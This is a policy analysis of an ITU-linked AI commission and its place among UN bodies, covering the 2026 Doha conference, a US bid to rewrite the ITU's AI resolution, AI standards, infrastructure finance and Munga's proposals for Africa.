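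The UN General Assembly's busiest weeks followed in New York. On 23 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to the Security Council about the rapid advance of AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). The same day, ITU official Fred Werner discussed AI's risks and opportunities in an interview, GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026). Commissioners could conveniently have met during these weeks, as the Broadband Commission had in New York in September 2024, but it is unclear whether any did.

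### The Doha conference

The ITU's member states held their four-yearly plenipotentiary conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November and re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed. Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* reports that she received 164 of 173 votes. Her second term lasts four years, so the Commission should keep her as vice-chair for that long, whether the "permanent" seat belongs to her or to her office.

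In the other elections, Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the ITU's development branch. Alexander (2026) noted in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that no African won any of the five top posts. The Commission's African members may therefore become more useful to Africa as a way to reach the ITU's leaders.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, on AI, governments agreed to promote secure use, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. Its account of the results does not mention the Commission. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts, the full record of decisions, so outsiders cannot easily check whether delegates discussed the Commission.

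A United States proposal to rewrite Resolution 214, the ITU's mandate on AI, could have caused the Commission serious trouble. The United States wanted to prohibit work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, delete references to shared concerns, and replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, is the source of these details and describes the five other proposals on the resolution, including one from China, India and Viet Nam, as modest.

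The ITU provides the Commission's secretariat. The AI Trust focus area covers how much intervention AI needs and from whom, which is a question of governance and regulation. If the American text had passed, ITU staff might have had to stop working on that question.

The published priorities still use the term "AI", so the renaming probably failed. They mention standards and training but not governance or ethics, which could mean either that the United States was defeated on the prohibition or that it won a favourable compromise. Benioff insisted in July that the Commission makes no rules, and that position may help protect it.

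### Doubts about global agreement

At the July summit, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules and not just "a performative seat at the table". She replied that the UN is the sum of 193 member states and that agreement among them is "almost impossible", according to Tech Policy Press.

Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, made a narrower claim. He said that binding global frameworks for AI are essentially out of reach in the current political climate. What remains, in his view, is "national frameworks applied globally", plus the policies that companies apply to their users everywhere. (Adel Darwish of Bahrain won the Doha election for Lamanauskas's post.)

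Baerbock's answer was too pessimistic if she meant every kind of agreement. The Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in 2025, and 158 states signed the Final Acts in Doha. Those agreements created meetings, reports and work programmes, but none of them sets rules on what AI developers may build, which is consistent with what Lamanauskas said.

Axios had similar doubts about the Commission's ability to agree on concrete goals. But the Commission has an easier task than the Assembly, because its 44 members chose to join and do not need the consent of 193 governments. They could also avoid the hardest subjects and work on plans that do not require the United States and China to agree, such as training nurses to use AI.

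### Promises by companies

If Lamanauskas is right, company policies matter a great deal. A person in Togo who uses an American chatbot mostly depends on rules the developer wrote for all its users. If the six AI developers on the Commission all agreed to publish which languages they had tested for medical questions, people in dozens of countries would benefit without any new laws.

The July meeting produced no public promise of this kind. OpenAI is not a member, and Altman's appearance in New York shows that the head of a leading developer can address governments at the highest level without joining the Commission.

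The ITU can also collect promises without the Commission. According to O'Grady's *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI*, in November the agency and the presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, launched the Antalya AI Pledge, which invites organisations to commit to climate-conscious AI. The pledge is much like the Commission's planned calls to action, but it did not require two co-chairs and 41 other commissioners besides Bogdan-Martin. To justify assembling them, the Commission would have to get promises that companies would not make by signing such a pledge.

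### Money for infrastructure

The ITU has a good record of attracting pledges, such as the $100 billion promised to its Partner2Connect coalition. Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body* put the number of people offline at 2.2 billion. The pledges amount to about $45 for each of them, which is little even if every pledge results in a finished network.

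This is evidence that companies respond when the ITU asks, but also that the ITU had a way to ask them before the Commission existed. The Commission's advantage would be in large projects that need several partners at once. A data centre, for example, might need a government as its first customer, a telecoms company to connect it and a chip company to equip it, and all three kinds of partner have seats on the Commission.

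Munga suggests that the Commission help raise private equity and "blended" finance, in which public or charitable money makes a project safer for private investors. For example, if investors consider a $100 million data centre in Africa too risky, a development bank could provide $20 million and agree to take losses first. Private investors might then provide the other $80 million.

The Commission has no members from the World Bank, the African Development Bank or any other development bank, though such a bank would be an important partner for these deals. Its members do include two venture capital investors and the head of the UN Development Programme. The founders could include someone from a development bank when they add commissioners.

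### Attention

The ITU's 2024 advisory body on undersea cables shows how a group without powers might get a subject onto governments' agendas. It adopted its final recommendations in July 2026, according to ITU. Four months later, governments in Doha made cable resilience one of their priorities.

The recommendations may have helped, but the timing does not prove it, because cables carry over 99% of the world's international data traffic and governments had reason to worry about them anyway. The cable group also had a much easier job than the Commission. It had one subject and finished in under two years, while the Commission has three broad focus areas and no end date.

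A president and a famous chief executive could do more by drawing attention to neglected subjects, such as the electricity supply of rural clinics or the lack of medical data in African languages. AI as a whole already has the Security Council's attention and hardly needs more.

According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission can make it harder for companies and states to act alone. This might work on a company that cares about its reputation with the participating governments. It is less likely to work on the United States, which voted against the Scientific Panel in February and tried to narrow the ITU's mandate in November.

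### Technical standards

Some people at the July summit thought standards could succeed where treaties fail. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards branch, called them the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Engineers can agree on how to run a test without their governments agreeing on what to ban, and companies have commercial reasons to use the resulting standard. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable".

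The commercial argument is sound, even though both men work for organisations that write standards and would be expected to make it. A hospital choosing between two AI products can compare them more easily if both were given the same test.

The ITU adopted such a standard, Recommendation F.748.44, in March 2025. It covers benchmarking (comparing models on common tests) for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build products on. Its backers at the ITU call it the first international standard of its kind. A group led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, is now turning it into a working system for evaluating models.

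The ITU's new focus group on AI agents is at an earlier stage. ITU (2026) distinguishes identity systems, which establish who is acting, from trustworthiness, which determines whether that actor is reliable. For example, if a patient's AI agent asks a hospital's agent for medical records, the hospital needs to know whom the patient's agent represents and have some assurance that that agent will not pass the records to anyone else.

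The group's task is to write common definitions, technical designs and criteria for checking agents continuously. It planned to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027. Any interested expert can join.

Neither example is the Commission's work. F.748.44 is 16 months older than the Commission, and the focus group reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's expert group on security standards.

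Standards also have weaknesses. They are voluntary and take time to develop. The focus group will do preparatory work for standards on agents, which companies are already selling. Standards are also political, because the people who choose the tests influence what counts as a safe model. An American developer may be reluctant to accept a testing system whose development is led by a Chinese state institute, even if the tests are good.

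The Commission could help with this. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas China has planned and organised its part in standards work. The Commission gives the ITU's head direct access to the leaders of Amazon, Nvidia and other Western companies. If those companies sent good engineers to the focus group, its standards would probably be better and more companies would use them. The ministers on the Commission could go further by requiring a standard in public contracts, which would make it compulsory for anyone selling AI to their governments.

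### Does the Commission duplicate other UN bodies?

The open letter in July had asked the ITU how the Commission fits in with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. On paper their tasks differ:

| | Commission | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find practical steps and get commitments | Assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss how to govern AI |
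| Participants | 44 leaders, mostly from companies | 40 experts serving as individuals | All UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society |
| Output | Calls to action | A yearly report and shorter briefs | A summary by the co-chairs, with "common understandings" to follow in 2027 |
| Founders | Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |

The UN designed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as a pair. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would give independent assessments to the Global Dialogue. Neither is responsible for organising projects afterwards, so there is room for another body to do that.

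The Commission's plan to "examine" AI is harder to justify. Its questions about the limits of language models and the concentration of computing power fall within the Scientific Panel's remit, and the panel is better equipped to answer them. The panel also has some of the same industry knowledge as the Commission. Besides Barral of Google DeepMind, the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.

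The Commission's meetings overlap less with the Global Dialogue than they seem to. allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026) shows that companies attend both. But thousands of people took part in the Global Dialogue, too many to negotiate a contract or plan a data centre together. The Commission, as a group of 44, might be able to do such work, especially if it split into smaller groups.

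The more serious overlap is with the ITU's own programmes, which already include a lab for developing economies, a skills coalition, a connectivity coalition and a climate pledge. If the Commission announces a training scheme in 2027, the ITU might have run it anyway. The Commission adds something only if its members bring money, staff or policy changes that those programmes could not get without it.

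### Munga's proposals for Africa

Munga asks the same question of the Commission, namely what it can deliver that other bodies cannot. Her answer starts from plans that African governments already have. The African Union's AI strategy sets priorities for using the technology, and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence lists seven things the continent needs to build, including talent, data, computing power and investment. She then picks out five issues:

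| Issue | Munga's evidence | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI divide | Africa has under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Some 36% of Africans use the internet, and 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. | Help build infrastructure, data, skills and research |
| Finance | A proposed $60 billion AI fund has not started. Infrastructure funding falls short by $68 billion to $100 billion a year. | Attract private equity and blended finance |
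| Governance | African countries are starting to move from AI strategies to laws, with Nigeria among the first. | Promote standards and work with the bodies that set them |
| Uses of AI | African economies have too few formal jobs for their young people. Ethiopia has a programme to train five million coders. | Help young people build products that sell |
| Risks and harms | AI may disrupt jobs and concentrate power in a few countries. Harms already include exploited data workers and state surveillance. | Take these up under AI Trust, together with the Scientific Panel |

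Her figures show how much Africa needs, but not that the Commission can provide it. The Commission is best placed to help with finance and uses of AI, where its companies have money and customers. Electricity is a harder problem. Munga considers it a precondition for the rest, but none of the three focus areas mentions it. The African Union commissioner Lerato Mataboge could raise it, since her responsibilities include both energy and infrastructure.

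Munga's main proposal is that the Commission work out practical responses to the Scientific Panel's yearly report. This would give each body a clear job, since the panel must not tell governments what to do and somebody else has to turn its findings into plans.

The panel warned in its preliminary report that policymakers may not get the evidence they need to govern AI until it is too late to act. The AI developers on the Commission hold some of that evidence, such as the results of their safety tests and data on how people use their products. As a first step, they could agree to give it to the panel every year, in a form that protects users' privacy.

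A commission with a corporate majority might readily adopt a finding about skills but ignore a less welcome one about the power of a few large companies. It could guard against this by responding publicly to every major finding, including those it does not intend to act on.

The timing suits her plan because the Scientific Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, probably about two months before the commissioners' 2027 meeting. That would give the commissioners time to choose findings and look for partners.
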